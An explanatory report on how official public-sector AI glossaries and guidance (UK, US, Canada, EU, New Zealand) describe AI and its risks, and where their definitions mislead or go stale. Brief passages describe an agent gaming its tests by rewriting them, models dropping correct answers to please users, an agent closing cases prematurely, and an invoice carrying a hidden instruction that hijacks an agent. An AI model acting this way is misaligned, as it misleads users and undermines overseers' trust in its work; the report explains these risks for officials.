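# How official public-sector AI explainers describe AI and its risks, and the errors they spread

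## What official AI explainers are, and the basics needed to check them

Official AI explainers are the glossaries, playbooks, guides and briefings in which public bodies tell officials what artificial intelligence (AI) is, how to use it and what can go wrong. Many of them date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and civil servants began to try it in their work. Their audience is large. In the United Kingdom alone, over 221,000 civil servants took part in a government learning programme on AI between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Baroness Lloyd's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official who never studies the subject further will rely on a mental model, a simplified picture of how something works that a person uses to predict what it will do. The official will then use that picture to decide whether to trust an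 answer, sign a contract or let a system act on its own.

### Who writes them, and with what force

A glossary usually comes from a standards body, and nobody is required to follow it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a beta release in spreadsheet form. NIST's stated goal is to make readers aware of the several meanings a term can have, without declaring one of them correct, so an official who looks up a term there may not be able to settle an argument about what it means.

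Governments write playbooks for their own staff. The main British one, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025), opens with ten principles, then explains the technology, how to build and buy systems, and the law, ethics and security of using them. According to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), over 50 government experts worked on it, with contributions from more than 20 departments and public bodies. Its acknowledgements also include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all of which sell AI. A playbook has roughly the standing of an employer's instruction. It is not law, though some passages on what officials "must" do restate duties found elsewhere, such as in data protection law.

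Guidance from a regulator carries more weight, because the regulator can also investigate and impose penalties. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, explains how it interprets that law when applied to AI. A court may interpret the law differently, but an organisation that ignores the regulator's view takes a risk. Security agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre write advisories for the people who run computer systems. An advisory describes attacks and recommends defences, usually in more technical detail than a playbook, because readers need that detail to protect their systems. Parliamentary researchers write briefings that inform members before a debate or vote but don't tell anyone what to do.

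Some documents go beyond advice, though officials can easily mistake them for advice. The UK Government's *PPN 017*, a procurement policy note on transparency about AI, applies to all central departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies. In *Public Sector*, the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament that since February 2024 departments and arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which they publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency, or DTA (2025), provides step-by-step advice on buying AI, with a policy, a technical standard and an impact assessment tool in separate documents.

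### Which British guidance is in force

It is hard for a British civil servant to find out which general guidance on AI applies. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, a short early text, told officials never to put sensitive or personal information into public chatbots. The UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) replaced it in January 2024, and the Playbook replaced the Framework in February 2025. These early changes were easy to follow because each time the government put a notice on the old page naming the successor.

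In May 2025 the government launched the AI Knowledge Hub, a website of case studies, prompts and how-to pages. In March 2026 Lloyd wrote that the Hub "supersedes the AI Playbook for Government", but in August 2026 GOV.UK still carried the Playbook with its original date and no notice that it had been replaced or withdrawn.

Other official pages mostly treat the Playbook as current. In its roadmap for digital government, the Government Digital Service said the Hub brings together "key guidance like the AI Playbook", which makes the Playbook part of the Hub's contents rather than its predecessor. The roadmap also scheduled an update of the Playbook's "Buying AI" section for April 2026, the month after the ministerial answer. *AI Insights*, the Government Digital Service's series of technical articles supplementing the Playbook, got a revised introduction on 13 March 2026. In May 2026 the Government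 Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* still recommended the Playbook to government analysts, and the government's data manual, in *AI and data-driven technologies*, listed the Playbook and the Hub together. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*, a collection page on GOV.UK, included the Playbook but not the Hub, though the omission is weak evidence because the page had not been updated since June 2025.

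The Government Digital Service promised regular updates when it launched the Playbook, but by August 2026 the page showed none, so the new buying section had apparently not arrived. In a spring 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the minister, Murray, wrote that his department was moving its focus away from "writing new guidance for officials", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He was explaining a delay to a strategy on buying technology and did not mention the Playbook, but his remark is consistent with its owners having stopped maintaining it.

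The AI Knowledge Hub's editors claim less authority than "supersedes" implies. They write that the Hub is not "a comprehensive source of AI policy", that it links to official guidance where that exists, and that new contributions should be usable summaries "instead of authoritative or comprehensive guidance".

Its pages can also change quickly. The AI Knowledge Hub's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a page labelled "draft", advised civil servants to use AI only when needed, to pick the smallest model that would do the job and to send as few prompts as possible, with no need to say thank you. On 28 September 2026, Haslam (2026), in *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*, described this advice as draft guidance. Three days later, Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported that the AI minister, Kanishka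 Narayan, had ordered changes to guidance with the same advice because it did not reflect ministers' ambitions for wider use. Koopman described the text as published, so its status at the time was uncertain. The Playbook's second principle contains a milder version of the advice, that officials should use AI "only when relevant, appropriate and proportionate".

The Framework and the guidance before it are no longer in force. The Playbook is best read as published guidance that nobody has formally withdrawn but nobody appears to maintain. The Hub is maintained, but official guidance and departments take precedence over it. The rules officials must obey come mostly from the general law, the mandatory standards and their department's own AI policy, which the Playbook, the Analysis Function and the Hub all tell them to follow.

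| Document | Issuing body | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* | UK Government | Last updated January 2024 | Superseded by the Framework |
| *Generative AI Framework for HMG* | UK Government | January 2024 | Withdrawn; superseded by the Playbook |
| *AI Playbook* | UK Government | February 2025 | No withdrawal notice by August 2026; superseded according to a minister |
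| AI Knowledge Hub | Government Digital Service | May 2025 | Live; summaries and examples, not comprehensive policy |
| *AI Insights* | Government Digital Service | Introduction updated March 2026 | Live supplement to the Playbook |
| *PPN 017* | UK Government | Revised for the Procurement Act 2023 | Applies to central government bodies |
| *The Language of Trustworthy AI* | NIST | 2023 | Beta; no legal force |
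| Guidance on buying AI | DTA | December 2025 | Complements Australia's AI policy and technical standard |

### How a language model produces text

The early UK Government guidance for civil servants explained in one sentence how a chatbot works, saying that it answers "by probabilistically choosing words from a series of options it classifies as plausible". This is close to right as a description of the last step, but it leaves out where the probabilities come from.

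A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest AI systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, according to the UK Government's Playbook. Before any text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the network reads and writes only tokens.

Training starts with parameters set more or less at random and a huge collection of text from web pages, books and computer code. The developers run the network on a stretch of text, and it outputs a probability of coming next for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand tokens or more. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a *p*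 of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so the penalty is much larger when the network gave the correct token a low probability. An algorithm then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. The developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

The network learns grammar and facts during training, without anyone entering them by hand, because they help it predict the next token. To put a high probability on the right token after "The capital of Australia is", its parameters have to encode something about Australia. The finished model can reproduce some passages of its training texts word for word, but it has no stored copy of those texts to look things up in. The same process produces both true and false sentences, so a model can hallucinate, meaning produce plausible output that is false or made up, without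 malfunctioning.

To generate an answer, a program runs the network on the user's prompt and draws the next token at random according to the probabilities the network outputs, which is called sampling. The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the model outputs an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most likely one. Sampling is a large part of why the same question can get a different answer the second time, a variation the AI Knowledge Hub mentions to civil servants.

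In ordinary use, a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. The model can draw only on those parameters and its context, which is the text the program feeds in, such as instructions, earlier messages, search results and uploaded documents. If a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, the software around it has usually saved notes and put them back into the context.

### What post-training and tools add

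A network that has only had this first pass over text is good at continuing text. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and behaves. Developers train the network on example conversations, then let it produce many answers, score them, and adjust the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. For tone or helpfulness, the scores may come from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score answers by testing whether the result is correct or the code runs. Training with automatic checks has produced models that write out long working before they answer, which raises their success on hard problems.

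After post-training, the model still produces one token at a time. But its probabilities now reflect what the developers rewarded, including anything they rewarded by mistake, instead of estimating what would come next on a web page.

An LLM on its own only outputs text. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. An ordinary program wrapped around the model provides the tools, such as a search engine, calendar, database or command line, and the developer lists them in the context. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then generates the next step. Suppose an official asks an agent to find a supplier's overdue invoices and write to the supplier. The model requests a database search, gets a list back, requests two of the records, drafts an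 email and requests that the mail program send it. The model generates each step token by token, as it does in a chat, but a mistake in the first search can now cause an incorrect email to be sent. A sentence that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice also enters the same context as the official's instructions, so the model may follow it.

Alignment refers both to whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend and to the work of making it do so. One kind of alignment failure is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

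### When a simplification counts as an error

Every explainer simplifies, so a gap between an official description and the full technical account is not by itself an error. A simplification counts as an error if it would lead an official to expect something the system will not do, or fail to expect something it will do.

By that test, the early guidance did no harm when it described a model as choosing words. Models choose tokens, but a reader who thinks in words will still predict nearly everything correctly, apart from oddities such as trouble with counting letters. The same UK Government document is more misleading when it says "These systems learn based on the information you enter" as a reason to keep government business out of public chatbots. The advice was sound, because a provider may keep what users type and train later models on it. But an official who took the sentence literally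 would expect that correcting a chatbot on Monday improves the answer a colleague gets on Tuesday. It normally does not, because the model's parameters are fixed. The AI Knowledge Hub later worded the warning better, saying that AI systems "may use content you give them as training material" and that paid services may let users stop this.

The answer can also change over time. The Playbook's text dates from February 2025, and a description that fitted the chatbots of that time may mislead an official who applies it to a system that works through a problem at length and then acts through tools.

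## How official glossaries define the same terms, and where the definitions come from

An official who looks up an AI term will get a different definition depending on the glossary. In the United Kingdom, the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) glossary and prompt library* has short entries for civil servants with no technical background. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which writes research briefings for the UK Parliament, has a longer glossary to support them. In the United States, the defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a lexicon of 164 entries. NIST's glossary is larger, and the Oregon Legislature hosts a copy of NIST's table of definitions. American and European experts wrote the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Its second edition, from 2024,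 contains only new and amended terms.

| Term | Government Analysis Function | POST | NIST | Chief Digital and AI Office | EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Technology that makes computers more useful and able to do complex tasks alone; OECD wording as an alternative | Products and services that are "adaptable" and "autonomous" | Five definitions, four of them of a field of study | A machine-based system that predicts, recommends or decides, for "human-defined objectives" | A machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives" |
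| Large language model | Systems that process language so as to "mimic the way humans communicate" | A foundation model that learns from vast amounts of text and can "infer new content" | One definition: deep-learning language models that learn from up to terabytes of text | NIST's definition, plus examples such as GPT-4 | A revised version of NIST's definition |
| Hallucination | "When AI makes up information" | Plausible but inaccurate text from a model that cannot tell whether its phrases are accurate | Two definitions: output unfaithful to its source, or a bot confidently stating something untrue | An inaccurate but plausible term or phrase | "Confabulation": false responses that can appear plausible |
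| Agent | "Small computer programmes that can perform tasks on your behalf" | No entry | No general entry | Three senses, one of them a program that uses an LLM, planning and external tools | Appears only under reinforcement learning |
| Bias | Systematic errors that lead to unfair or inaccurate outcomes | Bias that enters through data or design | Five definitions, from statistics to law | No entry; "equity" instead | Differential treatment of groups; separate entry for harmful bias |

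### What a reader would expect from each definition

Four of NIST's five definitions of AI describe a field of study, which does little to help an official decide whether a particular tool counts as AI. The other glossaries define AI as something a department could buy. The main definition from the Government Analysis Function is so broad that it would cover a payroll system from the 1980s. Its alternative definition, which the UK Government's Playbook took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is narrower. The EU–US list uses the same wording, which says an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A traditional payroll program does not infer, because a programmer wrote every step of the calculation. The EU's AI Act uses very similar language, so whether a tool "infers" can become a legal question.

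Glossaries can also use the same word in different senses. POST quotes a 2023 government policy paper describing AI as "adaptable", and explains that trained systems often find patterns in ways their programmers did not envision. In the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list, adaptiveness means that a system can change its behaviour while in use, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to one person's voice. A language model with fixed parameters can be adaptable in POST's sense without learning anything from its users. An official who took "adaptable" in its everyday sense would expect every AI system to improve with use.

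The defence lexicon takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, in which the system works towards "human-defined objectives". A reader would expect from this that someone chose and wrote down the system's goals. The OECD's phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", also covers goals that nobody stated.

From the five entries on large language models, a reader learns mainly that the models involve a great deal of text. None explains that a model produces text one token at a time, the fact that would most help a reader predict its behaviour. Parts of that explanation appear under other headings: POST mentions predicting the next word under "transformers", the Chief Digital and AI Office mentions predicting the next token under "pre-training", and the EU–US experts use next-word prediction as an example under "model".

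The Government Analysis Function's glossary describes language models as mimicking human communication, which could lead a reader to expect human habits, such as hesitating when unsure. The glossary has a sensible entry on anthropomorphising, which gives "understands" as an example of a word that attributes human traits to a machine. But its entry on natural language processing says the technology enables computers to "understand" text and speech.

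The definitions of hallucination differ on whether the output has to be false. Suppose a department asks a model to summarise 400 responses to a consultation, and the summary includes a true statistic that no respondent mentioned. One of the two NIST definitions in the Oregon Legislature's copy counts this as an "extrinsic hallucination", because nobody can verify the statistic from the source documents. POST and the defence lexicon require inaccuracy, so the statistic is not a hallucination under their definitions. That NIST definition is more useful for this task, since the department wanted to know what the respondents wrote.

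The glossaries also differ on why hallucinations happen. POST attributes them to the model's inability to check its own phrases, along with biased training data and a lack of up-to-date information. The EU–US experts attribute them to statistical prediction and the repetition of training data or patterns. The Analysis Function gives no cause, so its definition doesn't help readers judge when to be most careful.

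The glossaries differ most on agents. From the Government Analysis Function's entry, a reader would expect an agent to resemble a spreadsheet macro, a short program that follows steps written in advance. The word "small" is misleading because the program may depend on one of the largest models in existence. The entry also omits that the model chooses its own steps. The Chief Digital and AI Office describes a program that relies on a large language model for "complex tasks that require task planning and the use of external tools". A reader of that definition would know to ask which tools the agent can use and who checks its plan.

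The defence lexicon's definition is better, although it is older. Several of the lexicon's entries describe the situation "as of December 2023". The Analysis Function's page links to a glossary of key terms "for 2026 and beyond", so somebody has presumably edited it since late 2025. By then, civil servants were much more likely to encounter an AI agent at work than in 2023.

Bias has the widest range of meanings. NIST's five definitions include discrimination against particular people, systematic differences in how groups fare, and a formula from statistics. The formula defines the bias of an estimator θ̂ of a quantity θ as E(θ̂) − θ, the difference between the estimator's average over repeated samples and the true value. By this formula, a tool that overestimates every applicant's waiting time by three days has a bias of three days. It is also biased under the Government Analysis Function's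 definition, which covers systematic errors with "unfair or inaccurate outcomes".

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defines bias as differential treatment of different groups. By that definition the same tool is unbiased, because it makes the same mistake for everyone. A tool that correctly predicted longer waits for rural applicants could be biased under the EU–US definition but not under the statistical one. The EU–US list treats harmful bias as a separate term, so a reader would not assume that every difference in treatment is wrong. If a supplier promises an unbiased product, the department needs to ask which definition the supplier means.

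Two glossaries would be of little help in that conversation. POST explains that bias can come from biased datasets or biased human decisions, but does not define it. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon has no entry for bias, though it defines "equity" as a principle that requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A reader who searches the lexicon for the word will also find the "weights and biases" of a neural network, where a bias is a kind of adjustable number unrelated to fairness.

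### Two ways of building a glossary

NIST collects definitions instead of choosing between them. Its staff and outside collaborators began work in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May, and had a list of roughly 500 by the autumn. They allowed up to five cited definitions per term and added columns for legal definitions, synonyms and notes. They looked first in existing glossaries, such as those in international standards and government reports, then in scholarly papers, online textbooks and software documentation, and finally on the wider web.

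The glossary gives multiple definitions of a term less often than its method suggests. When NIST described it in March 2023, 511 terms had at least one definition, but only 218 of those, or 43 per cent, had two or more. The other 293, including "large language model", had only one.

Where NIST gives several definitions of a term, readers can see that experts disagree and can trace each definition to its source. This is useful to people drafting laws or standards, but the definitions vary a lot in quality. One of the five for AI requires that machines "conduct themselves in agreement with life, spirit and sensitivity".

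NIST writes that the compilers checked every definition for technical accuracy, but parts of the table look unfinished. In the Oregon Legislature's copy, "emergent risks" has a related term but no definition. Under "fairness", someone left the note "We have to get the full definition from the book".

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council used the opposite method and had a small group of experts agree on one definition per term. The first edition had 65 terms. The group asked for comments between 27 October and 24 November 2023, received 34 contributions, amended 24 terms and added 13. A column beside each definition gives its source, often with a note such as "revision of own definition", so readers can tell which wording the experts borrowed and which they wrote. Nobody commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. That reading is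 generous, because respondents usually comment only on what bothers them.

The other three glossaries also mostly give one definition per term. The Chief Digital and AI Office lists separate senses where a word has several, including four for "benchmark", and warns that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" keeps evolving. The Analysis Function offers an alternative definition only for AI. Readers can act on a single definition, but they don't see the disagreement over the term, so they depend more heavily on the definition's source.

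### Where the definitions come from

The Chief Digital and AI Office lists sources beside the entries in its glossary. About a third of the entries (53 of 164) cite at least one page from a company that sells AI, software, data services or training. This count excludes news sites, personal blogs and small tutorial sites, so different criteria would change it somewhat. Nine entries cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and seven cite Amazon. The definition of "chatbot" comes from Oracle, and the definition of "hallucination" comes from IBM. The definition of "agent" in the sense that involves language models comes from an Amazon blog post that teaches readers to build agents with Amazon's products.

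The office relies on companies more for some subjects than for others. None of the 12 entries it files under security cites a company. Their sources are NIST, an executive order, a research paper and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit. Of the 24 entries on types of model, 11 cite a company, including the entry on neural networks, which uses Amazon's definition.

The lexicon takes its definition of a vector database from Pinecone, which sells them, but the definition is plain and accurate. The neural network entry is more concerning. It quotes an Amazon page that says the network resembles the human brain and lets computers "learn from their mistakes and improve continuously". Most models do not learn this way once they are in use. Experts who revised the definition of the same term for the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council wrote that most neural networks in AI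 "draw only loose inspiration from biology". Amazon may have meant its page only as an introduction for customers, but the claims carry more authority when a defence ministry prints them.

The Government Analysis Function names almost no sources for its glossary, so a similar count is not possible. The compilers appear to have borrowed some text. The entry on natural language processing has the British spelling "recognise" and, a few words later, the American "modeling". The entry for "data" includes a misplaced sentence saying that not all chatbots use AI, whereas the glossary's own entry for chatbots defines them as "AI personal assistants".

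The same page links to 11 other glossaries. At least four belong to companies that sell AI products (AiFA Labs, Expert AI, Google and Zendesk). Others come from the BBC, several universities and POST. The Analysis Function does not say which glossaries are commercial or which it considers reliable.

POST relies on companies least. Its entries mostly cite its own briefings and government documents, and its research is based on literature reviews and interviews and is externally peer reviewed. NIST takes one of its definitions of bias from the glossary of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM created, and one of its definitions of generative AI from the consultancy McKinsey.

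Glossaries can also be less independent than they look, because several may share one source. The definition of a large language model in NIST's table comes from a chapter of the 2022 book *AI Assurance* about using AI in economic policymaking. The Chief Digital and AI Office cites NIST for its entry and repeats most of the text. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council cites the book directly, and one of its experts, Reva Schwartz, is also an author of the NIST glossary. The definitions of language models in three of the five glossaries therefore agree largely because they come from the same page of that book.

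The original text divides language models into "generative" and "discriminatory" ones. The usual technical term for the second group is "discriminative", and in a glossary of trustworthy AI, "discriminatory" could easily suggest unfair treatment. The defence lexicon copied the word, but the EU–US experts removed it when they rewrote the sentence.

### How POST's glossary spread

POST opens its glossary with a warning that definitions "are not universally agreed, move at a fast pace, and are interlinked". Its entry for "frontier AI" shows how quickly a definition can date. The entry uses the Government Office for Science's definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and adds that "currently" this mainly means a few large language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

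Google dropped the name Bard on 8 February 2024, when *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced that the product would "now simply be known as Gemini". A copy of POST's page stored in June 2026, 28 months later, still listed Bard. The outdated name does little harm on its own, because few officials will look for the product under that name. But it suggests that nobody had reviewed the entry in that time, and readers cannot easily tell which other entries are equally old. A lack of review may also explain why the glossary has no entry for agents.

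*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, includes "frontier AI" among terms that lack clear distinctions and that people often use interchangeably. It also argues that definitions can affect policy agendas and how enforceable laws are. POST's definition depends on "today's most advanced models", but the entry has no date, so readers can't tell which models it covers.

Dorset Council, a local authority in the south of England, used POST's text almost word for word in the glossary of its AI policy, including the sentence about Bard. Stored copies of the page date from December 2024 and September 2025, so Dorset was presenting Bard as a current frontier model at least ten months after the name disappeared. The glossary does not credit POST, but two leftover references show that the text was copied. Most of POST's references to its own briefings were removed, but "(PN 633)"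 remains in the entry on machine learning. The entry on artificial general intelligence still refers readers to "Super intelligence", an entry that Dorset left out.

Dorset also left out POST's warning that definitions change quickly, which gives readers of POST's page some reason to doubt an old-looking entry. Council employees in Dorset see the same entry inside a policy, with no sign of how old it is or where it came from.

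The Local Government Association, which represents councils, copied the text more carefully. It credits each definition either to "UK Parliament, 2024" or to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It kept the first part of POST's entry on large language models but cut the passage about the size of ChatGPT 3.5's training data, and it left out "frontier AI". Its version has aged better than the original because it removed the details most likely to date. For algorithmic bias it used the Turing Institute's definition, which, unlike POST's, defines bias itself as unfairness that privileges or disadvantages one group of users over another.

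*Key AI related terms to be aware of, with UK government explanations*, a page on the construction industry wiki Designing Buildings, also reproduces POST's entries. The title wrongly describes them as government explanations, since POST works for Parliament and does not speak for the government. The Analysis Function, by contrast, links civil servants to POST's original page.

Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (March 2026) still lists "Google Bard" as an example of generative AI, more than two years after Google renamed it. The policy's wording is different from POST's, so the council probably got the name from an earlier draft or some other source.

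Glossary writers can limit this kind of ageing by dating their examples and naming their sources. The Chief Digital and AI Office also named products that have since fallen behind, but it wrote that the leading language models included Llama-2 "as of December 2023". That sentence is still true, and a reader in 2026 can see that it is old. The New Zealand Government's *Glossary of AI terms* credits its description of the AI lifecycle to an OECD recommendation. The EU–US list has a nearly identical description, which its experts took from an OECD text that was still "forthcoming" in 2024. New Zealand's version adds a last stage, retiring the system, and readers can check the recommendation to see which version is current.

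## How official guidance describes AI and which risks it counts

Most guidance defines AI in a few lines, then gives officials lengthy instructions for using it. Every instruction rests on an assumption about how the system behaves. For example, officials are told to have a colleague read a draft on the assumption that a reader can spot the errors, and to limit an agent's permissions on the assumption that it might do something nobody asked for. Guidance from the UK, Canada, New Zealand and the European Union draws on at least six mental models of AI, often several in one document.

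### Six mental models

The simplest description is that AI is an office tool. The New Zealand Government tells agencies that "Usual rules apply" when they adopt generative AI, and suggests using it to summarise meetings, search documents and answer requests for official information faster. The UK Government's Playbook includes "You use the right tool for the job" among its ten principles. An official who thinks this way will rightly ask whether the tool suits the task, what it costs and whether an older technology would do better.

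People expect office software to work the same way every day and to fail visibly. A spreadsheet shows an error when a formula refers to a missing sheet, but a chatbot may describe an attachment that never uploaded.

The Government Digital Service has the same difficulty in its article on integrated agents, the assistants and automation tools built into everyday software. It welcomes a trend towards connecting computer systems through agents. Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), which follows rules that a programmer wrote and can become "frustratingly complex". An agent interprets plain-language instructions, which makes it easier to connect but harder to predict. The Government Digital Service warns that changes to the system behind an agent can alter the agent's behaviour, and says simpler agents are less vulnerable. Someone who thinks of the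 agent as an ordinary tool would have no reason to retest it after the supplier updates the model.

Several explainers describe a language model as a text predictor. According to the UK Government, it "selects and presents the response that is likeliest to be the right fit". This is the most useful description for someone reading a chatbot's answer, because it explains why a false sentence can sound as good as a true one and gives the reader a reason to be more careful on subjects that few people have written about. The description leaves out what developers add in post-training. An official who knew only about prediction would not expect a chatbot to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, yet a model can learn to do this if the people rating its answers prefer agreement.

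The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection law in the EU's own institutions. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), its guidance on the regulation that binds them, presents AI as a text predictor but also describes it in very different terms. It says that language models respond "based on patterns and relationships between words and phrases", but also that the models behind generative AI "mimic the human brain's learning and decision-making processes" and "comprehend" requests. The EDPS cites IBM for the passage about the brain. Readers who think the system comprehends requests may expect it to notice when it has not understood, instead of expecting the confident mistakes that pattern-matching suggests.

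Much of the practical advice treats AI as an assistant whose work someone checks. The New Zealand Government writes, "Keep humans in the loop". Officials know how to supervise a junior colleague, so they will review drafts and take responsibility for what goes out. Reviewers who know the subject can catch visible mistakes, but they easily miss omissions. In one of the EDPS's fictional examples, an EU institution uses generative AI to summarise job applicants' CVs, and staff verify every summary against what the candidate supplied. The precaution is right, since a summary that omits a degree looks complete, but it requires staff to read every CV, which uses up much of the time saved.

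The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that employees who check an AI agent's work may, under pressure, begin to treat its recommendations or rankings as decisions. They may also lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. The guide recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. The UK Government acknowledges that nobody can review a chatbot's answers before the public sees them, because the chatbot responds instantly. It therefore asks for human control at other stages, through full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool and a way for users to report problems.

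Human review can also affect an authority's legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that helps decide who gets public benefits can count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Weerts (2025) suggests in *Generative AI in public administration in light of the regulatory awakening* that an authority may avoid those duties if an official takes part in the decision, because the system then arguably does not determine the outcome. She adds that the authority should assess and document beforehand how much freedom that official has. Without such an assessment, an authority could claim that a system only assists the official, even if the official never has time to disagree with its output.

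Security guidance presents AI as an IT system to protect. Under the UK Government's third principle, services should be "secure to use and resilient to cyber attacks". Two of the Government Digital Service's three main concerns about integrated agents also relate to security: data leakage, and "shadow IT", meaning software that staff set up without authorisation. The third is that agents might make critical decisions without an expert. The Service recommends written approval before anyone switches an agent on, an inventory of all agents and continued monitoring. It also suggests that a department might forbid agents to send automatic reports to a group email address, because the user cannot always know who belongs to the group, a risk that an official who considered only the report's quality would probably miss.

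The New Zealand Government applies the same thinking when it distinguishes public AI systems, which anyone can use through a website, from enterprise systems, which an organisation sets up and controls. The distinction helps officials predict where confidential material may end up. It is less useful for predicting errors, because both kinds of system may run on the same model and invent the same references. Even without an attacker or a leak, an approved agent with the correct permissions can misread an instruction and send the intended recipients the wrong letter.

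Data protection regulators describe AI as technology that processes personal data, and the EDPS warns that this can happen "without necessarily being obvious at first sight". Personal data may be in the training texts, the prompts and the answers, and the model may reproduce some of what it memorised. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract a person's data from it or obtain the data through queries. An official who has read this will ask suppliers how they know that their models contain no personal data, and will also see that a false statement about a named person is a legal matter. That person may demand a correction, and if the correction affects the model itself, the developer may have to retrain it.

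Data protection law covers personal information, so it would not apply to a false statement about the load limit of a bridge. This limit is clearest with AI agents. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents, which explicitly does not count as guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. The risks it lists include purposes set too broadly, agents that process more personal information than their task needs, and confusion over which company in the supply chain is responsible. The list is useful for deciding which databases to connect to an agent, but an agent that ordered 4,000 chairs instead of 40 would raise none of these issues. That omission is consistent with the ICO's job of protecting personal information, but a department that read only this report would prepare for only some of the ways an agent can go wrong.

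The newest official descriptions present AI as an actor with delegated authority. The Government of Canada writes that an agent does tasks for officials "with the delegated authority you grant it". Its guide illustrates four levels of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the first level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting itself, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the fourth, it watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person. The subtitle of *Governing with agentic AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, similarly refers to machines acting "on government's behalf".

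The Government of Canada's guidance on AI agents adds two principles, "bounded autonomy" and "recoverability", to those in its earlier guide to generative AI, such as fairness and transparency. Bounded autonomy means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, with read-only access as the default where possible. Recoverability means that people can pause the agent and return it to a safe state, using a log that the agent cannot alter and an off switch outside the agent. When an agent's owner leaves the job, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else formally takes it over.

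One of the guide's case studies shows a risk that older descriptions of AI miss. A department sets up an agent to draft replies to the public and route cases. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing cases because certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. Some people get incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases. A supervisor who thought of the agent as a text predictor, or as an assistant who writes drafts, would have checked the wording of the replies and found nothing wrong.

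Delegation is still an imperfect analogy. A human delegate usually understands why a limit exists and can be held to account for ignoring it. The Government of Canada keeps a named human owner accountable, even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. Trust is harder to carry over from employees to agents. The guide says that the remaining risk may fall if an agent performs consistently over time, though the guide still requires monitoring. A year of good work is weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee if the supplier has replaced the underlying model in the meantime. The guide also mentions "misaligned task execution", a risk that arises from the agent's own choices.

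The UK Government's older Playbook describes agents mainly as a convenience. In its example of an order-processing system, one agent detects that a price is out of date and calls another to fetch the latest. The passage praises the simplicity of "letting the AI model itself figure out the best way" to reach the objectives, but names no risks of doing so.

### The Playbook's list of limitations

The Playbook separately lists five limitations of AI in general and five of generative AI. The right-hand column below gives the source each explanation implies.

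| Limitation | The UK Government's explanation | Implied source |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Systems tend to replicate bias in their training data; a model can also deviate systematically from the true values | Data, partly the model |
| Data quantity and quality | Too little data, or poor data, leads to inaccurate results | Data |
| Accuracy | Complete accuracy under all conditions is hard to achieve | None given |
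| Transparency and explainability | Some models are so sophisticated that it is hard to trace how an input led to an output | The model's structure |
| Cost and sustainability | Systems can be complex and expensive to build, run and maintain | The choice of system |
| Hallucination | Models return the most likely output without understanding it | How the model works |
| Lack of critical thinking, experience and judgement | Models can appear to reason but are "in no way sentient" | The nature of the model |
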